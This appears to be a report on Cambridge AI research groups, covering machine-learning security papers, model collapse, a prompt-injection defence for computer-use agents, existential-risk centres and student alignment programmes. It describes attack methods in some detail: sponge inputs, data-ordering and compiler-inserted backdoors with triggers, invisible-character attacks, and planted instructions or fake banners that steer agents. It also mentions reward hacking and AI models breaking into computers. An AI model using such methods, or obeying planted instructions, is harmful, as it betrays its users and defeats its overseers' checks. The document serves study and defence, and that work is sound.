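The Alan Turing Institute in London is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Cambridge founded it in 2015 with the universities of Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London and a public research council. Weller was the institute's programme director for AI and later its head of Safe and Ethical AI, according to the University of Cambridge.

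Weller also holds a Turing AI Fellowship, a research grant rather than a job at the institute, for work on trustworthy machine learning with applications in health and justice. It was one of 15 five-year awards for mid-career researchers that UKRI announced in November 2020. The British government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* describes the £46 million scheme, which the institute helps to run. Three other Cambridge researchers received fellowships: José Miguel Hernández-Lobato for designing molecules, Neil Lawrence for putting machine learning systems into use, and Zoubin Ghahramani for robust AI.

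The institute separately names established researchers as Turing Fellows if their interests fit its priorities. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Turing Fellows announced* lists two from the department, Krueger and Matthew Juniper, who combines machine learning with models from physics. The fellowships were meant to help AI research in Britain grow, but Krueger used the announcement to argue that people should prepare to go without some future AI technologies for a long time.

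Much of this work was about protecting the public from bad decisions, but in July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the institute to put defence and national security at the centre of its work and warned that its funding could come under review. The institute was already cutting jobs and closing projects. Staff complained to the Charity Commission in August about how its leaders were running it, and in September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation. Research on robustness fits a defence programme more easily than research on explaining decisions to the people they affect, because armies and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep their methods secret.

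It is unclear whether Weller still heads Safe and Ethical AI. Profiles from the University of Cambridge and the Bennett School (*Dr Adrian Weller*) list him in that post, but both are undated and use his older title, Director of Research. It is clearer that he is a senior researcher in Engineering at Cambridge and has a role at LCFI. The government still listed his fellowship in February 2025. On its original five-year schedule, it would have ended around the end of 2025 or in 2026.

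## Machine learning as a security problem

From 2020 onwards, Ross Anderson, Robert Mullins, Ilia Shumailov and their colleagues in Computer Science studied learned models as security researchers do, assuming that somebody wants the system to fail and will look hard for a way to cause that. Most research on trustworthy machine learning assumes that the people around a system want it to work. The group treated a model as one component of a larger system, which also includes the software that delivers its data, the compiler that turns it into machine code and the chip that runs it, and in which an attacker can target whichever component is weakest.

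Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people who should have it, integrity means nobody can tamper with data or results, and availability means the system responds when people need it. An attacker breaks confidentiality by questioning the hospital model until its answers reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that produce a wrong answer, break integrity. By 2020 researchers had studied both kinds of attack for years but had largely overlooked availability.

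### Inputs that waste energy

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, attacked availability with inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible. Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. A language model splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In one of the team's examples, a rare 16-letter word takes four tokens, a single typing error raises that to seven, and a string of the same length designed to split into many tokens takes 16. Strange input can also make a translation model write a much longer output. Computation grows roughly with the product of the input and output lengths, so four times as many input tokens and five times as many output tokens require about 20 times the computation.

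The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model. The team started with a pool of random inputs, measured the time or energy the model used on each, kept the tenth that used the most, spliced those together with random changes, and repeated. On very short inputs, sponge examples raised one English-to-German translator's energy use about 31 times and its running time about 26 times. On a simple grammar test, they raised energy use by only 11% at the same input length.

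They also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing how it worked. A 50-character input raised the response time from about a millisecond to six seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The team measured only the delay, because nobody outside Microsoft could measure the energy used. They reported the problem to Microsoft.

The energy use of image models was much harder to increase. These models usually resize every picture to the same dimensions, so the attacker can do little except stop the chip from skipping multiplications by zero, which raised energy use by 1% to 3%.

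Limiting how many requests each user can send doesn't solve the problem. If 1% of a service's requests take 30 times the normal amount of work, its total work rises by 29%, and if 10% do, it nearly quadruples. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much work ordinary inputs take and cutting off any run that goes well beyond that. A cut-off protects a phone's battery, but a driverless car still needs the result to respond to a pedestrian. Its designers have to plan for the slowest case or give the car a safe fallback when the vision system is late, such as slowing to a stop.

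Other researchers have extended the idea. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers versions that target object detectors and networks that adjust how much they compute. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an attack on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses.

### Clean data in a harmful order

Training normally takes examples in small random batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 5. Example A moves it halfway towards 0, and example B moves it halfway towards 10. If A comes first, the weight goes to 2.5 and then 6.25. If B comes first, it goes to 7.5 and then 3.75. Someone who controls the order can therefore control the final weight, even though both examples are genuine and the model sees each of them once.

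Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). The attacker controls some software between the stored data and the training program, such as the code that reads the disk. During the first pass through the data, the attacker trains a separate small model on the same examples without interfering. After that, the attacker uses the small model to rank the examples by difficulty and delivers them in a harmful order. The table gives test accuracy for the most damaging order the team tried.

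| Task | Normal training | Batches in a harmful order | Examples regrouped into harmful batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 90.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 75.6% | 51.5% | 18.0% |
| News articles | 90.9% | 90.4% | 56.5% |

The last column overstates the models' performance because each figure is the best result from any stage of training. For the regrouped batches, that result came from the first pass, before the attack began. Once it began, the models trained on photographs did little better than guessing.

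The team's second attack is harder to notice than one that leaves a model guessing, which a developer would notice. It plants a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data. Shumailov and colleagues instead searched for genuine, correctly labelled examples whose combined effect on the model's weights was close to that of doctored ones. The trigger then worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for doctored data. Results varied a lot between runs.

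An audit of the dataset would find nothing wrong. The developer would also have to check the order of the examples, for instance by generating it from a recorded random seed and confirming that they arrived in that order.

### Text that looks the same to a person

Computers store each character of text as a number. Unicode, the standard list of these numbers, had 143,859 characters when Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues examined it in *Bad Characters* (2021). Some are invisible. Others look identical to a letter from another alphabet, reverse the order in which neighbouring characters appear, or delete the character before them. A language model receives the stored numbers rather than the text a person sees on the screen.

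Boucher and colleagues used these characters to change models' output without visibly changing the input text. In one example, a translator turned a sentence that displayed account number 1234 into one with 4321. In another, a toxicity classifier's score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. They tested eight models, including commercial systems from Google and Microsoft, on five tasks. One hidden change could noticeably reduce performance, and three were enough to break most of the models. Invisible characters had no effect on some of the classifiers, probably because the software discarded them, but the other techniques worked on those classifiers.

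The team's most general defence is to turn the text into a picture and read it back with character recognition, so that the model receives only what a person would see. This stopped every attack on a translator that used invisible, reordering or deleting characters, and most of those that used lookalike letters. It also lowered the translator's quality score on ordinary text by 6.2%. Stripping out unusual characters takes less computing, but it can remove direction-control characters that Arabic and Hebrew text sometimes needs.

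The attacker exploits a difference between the screen's rules for handling text and the model's. The attack does not depend on a flaw in the screen or even, really, in the model, and a team that tested only the model would have no reason to look for the difference.

### A backdoor added after training

Developers use a compiler to translate a trained model into instructions that the chip in a phone or server can run. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified a widely used machine learning compiler so that it added a backdoor during this step. The compiled model contains a small extra routine that checks each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with one chosen by the attacker.

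One trigger was a pattern of gaps between uses of the word "and". Seven gaps of one to nine words each allow 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million. The one the team chose didn't occur in Wikipedia. The trigger for images allowed 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to search. The backdoor worked every time and didn't affect accuracy on other inputs. The same paper reports an average success rate of only 45% for the data-ordering backdoor, with a range from 16% to 91%.

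Inspecting the training data or the weights can't reveal this backdoor, because the compiler inserts it later. Retraining the original model doesn't help if the developer then uses the same compiler. A digital signature proves who supplied the compiled model, but not that their tools were uncompromised. Clifford and colleagues considered running each input twice, once with a little random noise to disrupt any trigger, but this doubles the computation and a more robust trigger would still work. They conclude that developers need provenance, a verifiable record of every step from the data to the machine code, and should refuse precompiled models for safety-critical work.

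An attacker who controls the compiler could already do plenty of other damage, so the result matters more for its implications for testing. A model can genuinely pass every test its developers think of and still contain behaviour that they have almost no chance of triggering.

### When models learn from models

Training data can also degrade without an attacker. As the web fills with generated text, new models learn partly from the output of older ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the decline this can cause over several generations "model collapse". Shumailov had moved to Oxford by then, and Anderson, a co-author, died before the paper appeared in *Nature*. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events, and by late collapse its output has little variety and barely resembles the original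 data.

The simplest case needs only a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood (the curve that makes those numbers most probable), draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and continue. A sample's own average sits slightly closer to its members than the true average does, so the fitted curve is slightly too narrow:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

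With *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

The theorem in the *Nature* paper assumes the standard statistical correction for this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, yet the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up.

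In the main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, and training on generated text alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

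Collapse is slower with more data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that for a bell curve the number of generations before collapse is roughly proportional to the sample size, so the same shrinkage would take about a million generations with a million numbers instead of 100. Rare words are lost sooner. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with about 82% for a word that occurs ten times.

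The main reply is that generated data don't have to replace the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse doesn't occur if the two accumulate together. In the bell curve example, this means fitting each new curve to the original 100 numbers plus everything generated since. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the total and does less harm, and the expected variance never drops below about 98% of the original.

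Later work mostly supports the reply but adds conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of clean data stays high. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-run effects of different companies' models learning from one another, which is closer to what happens on the web.

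The two sides disagree less than the paper titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues also wanted developers to preserve human data, and the results of their own run with 10% of the original articles were consistent with the reply. The theorem is correct for a process that discards all earlier data each time, but that process poorly describes how companies train models. The loss of rare material seems the more realistic worry, because a model can get worse on uncommon languages or unusual illnesses while its average score barely changes.

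### Planning before reading

Many AI agents now operate a computer for their user by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The text might tell the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger or to delete files. An ordinary agent looks at the screen before every action, so any page it visits can influence what it does next.

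Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team that included Mullins and Shumailov, removed that influence in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents that work with text, and divided the job as follows:

1. A planner, which is a language model that sees only the user's request, writes a complete program for the task. Since it can't look at the screen, it includes branches for whatever might turn up, such as a cookie banner or a failed click.
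2. When the program calls for it, a second model looks at the screen and returns a value, such as the position of a button or a yes or no on whether the login page is open.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and uses these values to choose among branches that the planner has already written.

If a forum post contains the instruction about passwords, it may fool the second model completely, but that model can only return a value. If the program has no step that sends a message, no message is sent. Security researchers call this control flow integrity, and it holds however cleverly the attacker words the instruction, as long as the attacker can't reach the planner.

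The drawback is that the system must plan for many things that never happen. Programs for computer use averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for the text-based tasks in earlier tests of CaMeL, and roughly half of the steps didn't run. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A variant that went back to the planner before each step used 29.6 times as many.

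Foerster and colleagues report that the defence retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Without the defence and with a limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks that a program could check. With the defence, the system solved 31 of these (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when any success in five attempts counted. A real user would have to recognise which attempt had worked, and a failed attempt might already have sent an email or changed a file.

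They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but that figure compares up to three defended attempts with one undefended attempt and includes 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as solved by default. Excluding those tasks, UI-TARS solved 60 undefended, while the defended system solved 51 on its first attempt and 77 within three. The defended system also used a frontier model to write its plans, and planner quality mattered far more than the choice of screen-reading model. The loss in performance should therefore shrink as planners improve.

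Control flow integrity fixes which actions an agent can take, but not the information that determines which ones it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this weakness branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie banner. The program included a step to find and close such banners, so the second model returned the fake banner's position and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicked through to the attacker's site. In another, tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels made the model return the wrong position for a button.

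The team tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking a second, independent model to check each answer. Both attacks could get past these checks. Stricter checks also rejected legitimate pages, and the second model raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent. Even so, an attacker who can only pick among steps the user's task requires is much less dangerous than one who can invent new steps.

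### Security and alignment

Alignment researchers can borrow security's focus on the worst case because training is also a search for weaknesses. When a language model learns to exploit an error in its reward model, the optimiser finds the error much as an attacker would, although nobody intends harm. The researchers who trained agents on the mazes with the highest regret were already using an adversary to look for wrong goals.

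The second useful idea is to get safety from the design of the system instead of the good behaviour of its parts. Foerster and colleagues assume that the screen-reading model will be deceived and limit what it can do when that happens, instead of trying to make it immune. The same limits would hold if the model had bad aims of its own, so this part of the defence also works against misalignment.

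The system fully trusts the planner, so if the planner misunderstands the user or pursues some other goal, the software will run the resulting program even if it is harmful. A person could read the whole plan before it runs, which is an advantage over an agent that chooses each step as it goes. But the plans average 213 lines of code, and few users would check one before every task.

Security work mostly protects a system from outsiders, which would not have helped the sepsis patient. Users have already given a model access to their files and accounts, so a model with the wrong goal doesn't have to break in.

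A model that misbehaves only in circumstances its testers never create would look, from the outside, much like one containing Clifford and colleagues' compiler backdoor. Their remedy is a verified record of every step, which would lead an investigator to the compromised compiler. But if ordinary training had produced the bad behaviour, the data, code and compiler could all be what the developers intended, and the record would show nothing wrong.

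## How the technical groups relate to Cambridge's existential-risk centres

Engineers and computer scientists at Cambridge study how AI systems fail, while two centres in the School of Arts and Humanities, CSER and LCFI, study what such failures could do to society. CSER works on existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. LCFI covers a wider range of questions about AI, from discrimination to the nature of intelligence. The technical groups' links with the centres have more often been joint titles and co-authored papers than day-to-day research.

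### How the centres began

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded CSER in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. According to CSER's own history, its first postdocs arrived in September 2015. Its staff work on biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

LCFI grew out of CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million for a ten-year centre, which opened in 2016 with Price as director. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had helped develop the proposal. He wanted LCFI to build on CSER's work on advanced AI but place it in a broader context, including autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence. Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley were partners.

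In November 2023 the university put both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes CHIA as the centre that develops AI and the other two as centres that study its social implications. This description leaves out LCFI's technical work on testing AI.

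Neither centre has a machine learning researcher in charge in 2026. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, became CSER's director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. CSER launched a textbook and course on nuclear weapons in 2026. Amadae's predecessor, the historian Matthew Connelly, started in July 2023 in a post funded for five years with help from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. At LCFI, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is executive director and the philosopher Stephen Cave is academic director. Henry Shevlin, one of LCFI's philosophers, has left for Google DeepMind. The Leverhulme grant was originally due to end around 2026.

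### Titles, papers, students and money

Adrian Weller has the most substantial joint appointment. He was leading the trust and transparency project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) when the centre opened, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016), and later became its programme director for Trust and Society. The project aims to establish when people can trust AI systems and when those systems may fail, so his work for LCFI and in Engineering has much the same subject. However, LCFI also lists his paper on optimising orthogonal matrices, which has no obvious connection with the centre's purpose.

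David Krueger was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as well as of Mila and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His CSER profile lists one related publication. He shared CSER's central concern, but his students and their computers were in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), and his CSER affiliation looks mostly nominal.

Zoubin Ghahramani was LCFI's deputy director from the start and introduced Stephen Hawking's speech at the launch. A later University of Cambridge profile, *Zoubin Ghahramani*, still lists him as deputy director, alongside his job as chief scientist at Uber. He can't have had much time for the centre by then. His involvement probably mattered more at the beginning, when a new centre run by a philosopher needed credibility with machine learning researchers. Miri Zilka's post, which Engineering and LCFI share,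 is a stronger link between the two.

The technical groups and the centres have published joint papers, but long author lists make it hard to tell how closely the researchers worked together. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024), for example, has 19 authors, including Weller and two CSER researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin.

There is less evidence of shared students. The clearest case is Katherine Collins, who worked with Weller and Mateja Jamnik on how people use language models for mathematics. She also wrote with researchers from both centres, but as a co-author rather than a jointly supervised student. LCFI's own master's students are a different group from those on Engineering's machine learning MPhil. They take degrees in AI ethics, and in the first years the course drew people from technology companies, law, journalism and the health service.

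Some money passed between the centres and Engineering. Weller has acknowledged Leverhulme funding through LCFI, alongside his Turing fellowship. Tallinn, a CSER donor, was also the listed source of the $1 million grant to Krueger's group, but this didn't give the group and CSER a shared budget or a reason to meet.

### Who wrote the paper on agency?

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), the publication on Krueger's CSER profile, best shows how such a collaboration worked. In it, Chan, Salganik and colleagues asked researchers who study fairness and accountability to prepare for systems that act with less and less human direction.

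Fourteen of the 22 authors were at Cambridge, including Krueger and his students Lauro Langosco and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, as well as Weller, Collins and Umang Bhatt, who now works at CHIA. Only John Burden, of CSER, listed one of the centres as an affiliation. According to the author notes, Krueger, Alan Chan of Mila and Tegan Maharaj of Toronto made major contributions to the paper's direction, and Chan, Maharaj and nine others made major contributions to the writing. Weller, Collins, Bhatt and Burden are on neither list. Avin, at CSER, commented on a draft. The work therefore came mostly from Krueger's circle and Mila, with modest help from Weller's group and CSER.

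Chan and colleagues define a system as more agentic the more it shows four features, especially in combination. The hospital model already has some of these features.

| Feature | Meaning | How the hospital model could gain more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so | Managers ask for fewer deaths and leave the method to the system |
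| Directness of impact | Its actions take effect without a person stepping in | It orders tests and discharges patients itself |
| Goal-directedness | It acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective | It changes whatever it can to improve the measure |
| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another over a long period | It moves staff this week to prepare for next month's admissions |

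Agency in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and it isn't the same as running unattended. A factory robot can work for weeks without an operator, but it repeats fixed steps and affects only the product, so Chan and colleagues call it autonomous but not an agent.

The definition has no rule for weighing one feature against another, so it can't be used to decide whether a system that plans further ahead has more agency than one that acts more directly. Chan and colleagues later suggest that society might set a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of sectors such as health care and the military. That would require a single measure of agency, which the definition doesn't provide, though they do call for research on metrics.

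### From more agency to more harm

The argument of the paper runs as follows:

1. Researchers keep overcoming the obstacles to building more agentic systems. By 2023 one system could collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples, and another could negotiate at human level in the board game Diplomacy.
2. Companies deploy such systems once they are useful. Google had used reinforcement learning to control cooling in data centres, and YouTube to recommend videos.
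3. Profit, military rivalry and scientific prestige will keep this going, and few laws stand in the way. Agency may also emerge without anyone intending it, as models improve in other ways.
4. More agentic systems bring harms that are slow, widespread and hard to reverse, and they can take control away from people.
5. Researchers should therefore look for these harms before companies deploy the systems.

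The forecast about development and deployment has held up well. In 2023 Chan and colleagues had to rely on early examples such as AutoGPT, a program that chained calls to GPT-4. Three years later, agents that operate a computer for their users are common enough for Foerster and colleagues to design defences for them.

The argument that agency leads to harm is weaker. One of the paper's examples, a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States, illustrates one algorithm's wide influence but doesn't depend on long-term planning. Chan and colleagues concede that many of the harms people attribute to social media don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods either. Their better evidence concerns systems that do plan. Training a recommender to maximise long-run engagement creates an incentive to change what its users want, because some tastes are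 easier to satisfy than others. In the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), Krueger described an experiment of this kind, using synthetic content, in which a recommendation system that was supposed to find suitable items instead made users more predictable.

The most ambitious claim is about collective disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to decide together how to run their communities. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Companies and governments might each hand over important functions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, until no human has much control over the result. Each organisation would add only a little to the risk, so none might be worried enough to stop. Alternatively, power could concentrate among the people who build and own the systems. Both routes are plausible, but the paper does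 not estimate how likely either is.

Some critics say that calling software an agent lets its makers escape blame. Chan and colleagues answer that people can remain responsible even when something else acts for them, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. They also consider the complaint that forecasts like theirs make progress seem inevitable, and reply that someone can campaign to ban a technology and still prepare for the campaign's possible failure.

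The paper appeared at the 2023 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, so it reached its intended audience. Some people who study the agents now in use have also read it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which is about how developers supervise software agents, cites it, but we can't tell from the citation whether those readers accept the part about disempowerment.

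### Animal tests for artificial agents

LCFI does its own technical research on how to find out what an AI system can do. Psychologists have long had this problem with animals, which can't explain themselves and may pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, so they use controlled experiments. If a crow finds food behind a barrier, the experimenter moves the barrier or makes it transparent to see whether the bird understands something about barriers or has only learned a route.

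*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapts such experiments for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers can train an agent in a simulated arena and then test it on the adapted tasks. The developers at first kept the test tasks hidden so that entrants in a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, couldn't train their agents on them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a newer version for psychologists as well as AI researchers.

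The method suits the problem Krueger's group studied in CoinRun, since a comparative psychologist would routinely move the coin. But the two lines of work seem to have developed largely separately.

### Eighteen scales instead of one score

A language model's average benchmark score is a poor guide to whether it will get a particular question right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. That average doesn't show how the model's chance of success differs between the easiest and hardest questions. José Hernández-Orallo, of LCFI and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, was the corresponding author.

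Their method rates the questions as well as the models. It rates each question's demands on 18 scales: 11 for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for other sources of difficulty, which are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A classic test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the written rubrics, and the team checked its ratings against people's. The model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings.

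The scale for the amount of work addresses a common way of making benchmarks look harder, which is to combine several easy tasks into one question. A model that does simple sums with 95% accuracy will get all ten sums in a question right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), though the arithmetic is no harder.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and gave each an ability profile on the same scales. In their simplest example, a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model should fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, even though its average ability is higher than the average demand. To make better predictions, the team trained a separate program to estimate the chance of success from the demand ratings. Its predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the question's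 text, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

The profiles also showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that wrote out long chains of thought were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Many benchmarks measured abilities they weren't supposed to, or had no questions at some levels of the ability they were meant to measure.

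All the models are now old, but this matters less than usual because the scales describe questions and don't depend on which models are available. Everything above the top level gets the same rating, "5+", so researchers will need to split it into finer levels as models improve. Even with finer levels, an ability profile predicts only whether a model can do a task, and a model with the wrong goal may still be able to do the right thing. Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for propensities that affect safety, which would come closer to measuring alignment.

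Of the 25 authors, only Collins was from Engineering and none were from Computer Science and Technology. Seven gave LCFI as an affiliation, two of whom were also in Psychology. Burden was an author again, this time for LCFI. But other AI researchers have adopted the method. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions and so reduce computation.

### Should extinction come first?

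Cambridge researchers disagree about how much attention the risk of extinction deserves. Krueger, then also a research director at the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, argued in the University of Cambridge's interview that it should have priority. He said AI systems were becoming more powerful and general, while developers couldn't reliably give them the right goals, as the work on reward hacking and goal misgeneralization had shown. He also said people are bad at making decisions together, which is why climate change and nuclear weapons remain unsolved problems, and that AI would require such decisions on a global scale. He thought there was a chance to build international rules before AI became part of too many important systems, and that every researcher should spend some time on the risks. "We need more talent on it and we may not have much time," he said.

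His group's experiments support the claim about goals, but they don't show that a system will become powerful enough to threaten everyone or that people would fail to stop it. Those parts of the argument depend on judgement. In the interview, Krueger also drew a starker lesson from the paper on agency than appears in its text, connecting it with systems whose goals are at odds with human existence. Chan and colleagues wrote about disempowerment and harm to marginalised groups.

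Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, doubts that "artificial general intelligence" is a meaningful idea. Koetsier interviewed him about this and his book *The Atomic Human* in *AGI*. Lawrence has compared the idea to an artificial general vehicle. A bicycle is good for crossing Cambridge but not the Atlantic, and no vehicle is best for every journey. If intelligence is like that, there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake humanity, and predictions of extinction that assume such a machine rest on a mistaken premise. Lawrence still takes AI's risks seriously, and the interview also covers the need to preserve human culture and the diversity of intelligence.

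The results from LCFI partly support him. If making a model bigger mostly adds knowledge, while letting it reason for longer mostly improves its logic, a single number for intelligence leaves out a lot. But the comparison with vehicles has a weakness, because one data centre can run many specialised programs at once, more like a fleet than a single vehicle. Krueger's worry also doesn't require a machine that is best at everything. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 needed to be good at breaking into computers, but not at unrelated tasks.

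Others object that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported this view in its 2024 statement on the Doomsday Clock, and noted that some experts consider the existential risk "highly speculative". In its *Response to the 2024 Doomsday Clock announcement*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk agreed with the *Bulletin* that AI's links to biotechnology and nuclear weapons add significantly to the danger, and that more should be done about the harm new AI systems could cause.

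Chan and colleagues argue against choosing between present and future harms. They say companies release systems under commercial pressure and with few legal barriers, "threatening the perpetuation of the same harms and the creation of novel ones". The two kinds of harm do seem to share causes. An untested hospital model and an untested frontier agent both reach the public because someone gains by releasing them early and other people suffer the consequences.

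Harms with the same cause don't always have the same remedy, however. A regulator that had to approve algorithms before use, as Chan and colleagues suggest, could catch both the hospital model and the agent. Their proposal to limit computing power would slow down only the largest systems, and a discriminatory lending model can run on a laptop. A government with money for only one of these policies would still have to decide whom to protect first.

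## Student programmes that train alignment researchers

Krueger complained that too few talented people worked on the risks of advanced AI. Several organisations in Cambridge, none of them a university department, try to bring more people into the field. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), a network of students and professionals, runs courses for beginners and a research programme called MARS. ERA, a separate non-profit, pays people to do a ten-week research project in the city.

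### From a first course to a paid assistantship

Newcomers can start with an introductory course or a six-week intensive course called the AI Safety Fast-Track, according to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH). The next step is membership, for which CAISH's *Membership Application* asks for a good knowledge of AI safety. Members discuss papers with invited researchers, who have included Krueger and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They also get priority for office space, machine learning bootcamps and a winter workshop.

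Students with stronger technical skills can apply for paid research work during term. *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantships (CASRA)* describes a scheme that places Cambridge students with AI safety professionals in the city for eight hours a week over one term. The organisers expected to offer fewer than ten places, ideally to people who had completed ARENA (a technical AI safety course) or something similar. Assistants work 64 hours in an eight-week term, so they can help with someone else's experiment but would hardly have time to run their own.

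The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) has paid staff and belongs to a larger organisation, Meridian. In 2025 it advertised for a programme manager, at £50,000 to £56,000 a year, to build "a reliable pipeline from education to real jobs".

Meridian, formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge, has more than 100 members and a shared office in the city centre with 30 standing desks. Membership is free because a grant covers the cost. Meridian also hosts visiting researchers for three to twelve months. Its company, Meridian Impact, acts as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing grants for projects that aren't legal entities. One such project is Geodesic Research, an alignment organisation founded in July 2025.

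### One round of MARS

MARS originally stood for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, and CAISH now calls it Mentorship for Alignment Researchers. Small teams work on projects that more experienced researchers have proposed. The fifth round, MARS V, took place in 2026. Its timetable, as given in Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026), an events listing, was roughly this:

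1. Applicants sent in a general form by 3 May. They had more than 20 projects to choose from.
2. Mentors chose their teams. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* describes how this worked in the previous round: people who passed the first stage had a week to complete tasks for particular mentors, at up to two hours per mentor, and mentors could then interview or test them further.
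3. Teams prepared for two to four weeks.
4. They met in person for a week in July.
5. They worked remotely for eight to ten weeks, for 8 to 15 hours a week or more, with a research manager to help them.
6. They wrote up the results as a preprint, a conference paper or a forum post.

Each MARS team had at least $2,000 for computing, which would buy 1,000 hours on a data-centre GPU at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That could have paid for the best-of-*n* tests in the study of reward model ensembles by Krueger's group, but perhaps not for the study's reinforcement learning.

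Participants work unpaid. In 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub paid mentors $30 an hour for about ten hours in the first week and for weekly check-ins after that. If each check-in lasted an hour, a mentor earned about $600 for the whole project. Mentors can withdraw if they find no applicants they want to work with.

Some of the 2026 projects continued lines of research from Cambridge groups. One used probes on several layers of a language model to detect jailbreaks while the model was still writing its answer. Another, with James Lucassen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was about AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model has bad aims. The team planned to test rules for when an untrusted model should hand over to a trusted one.

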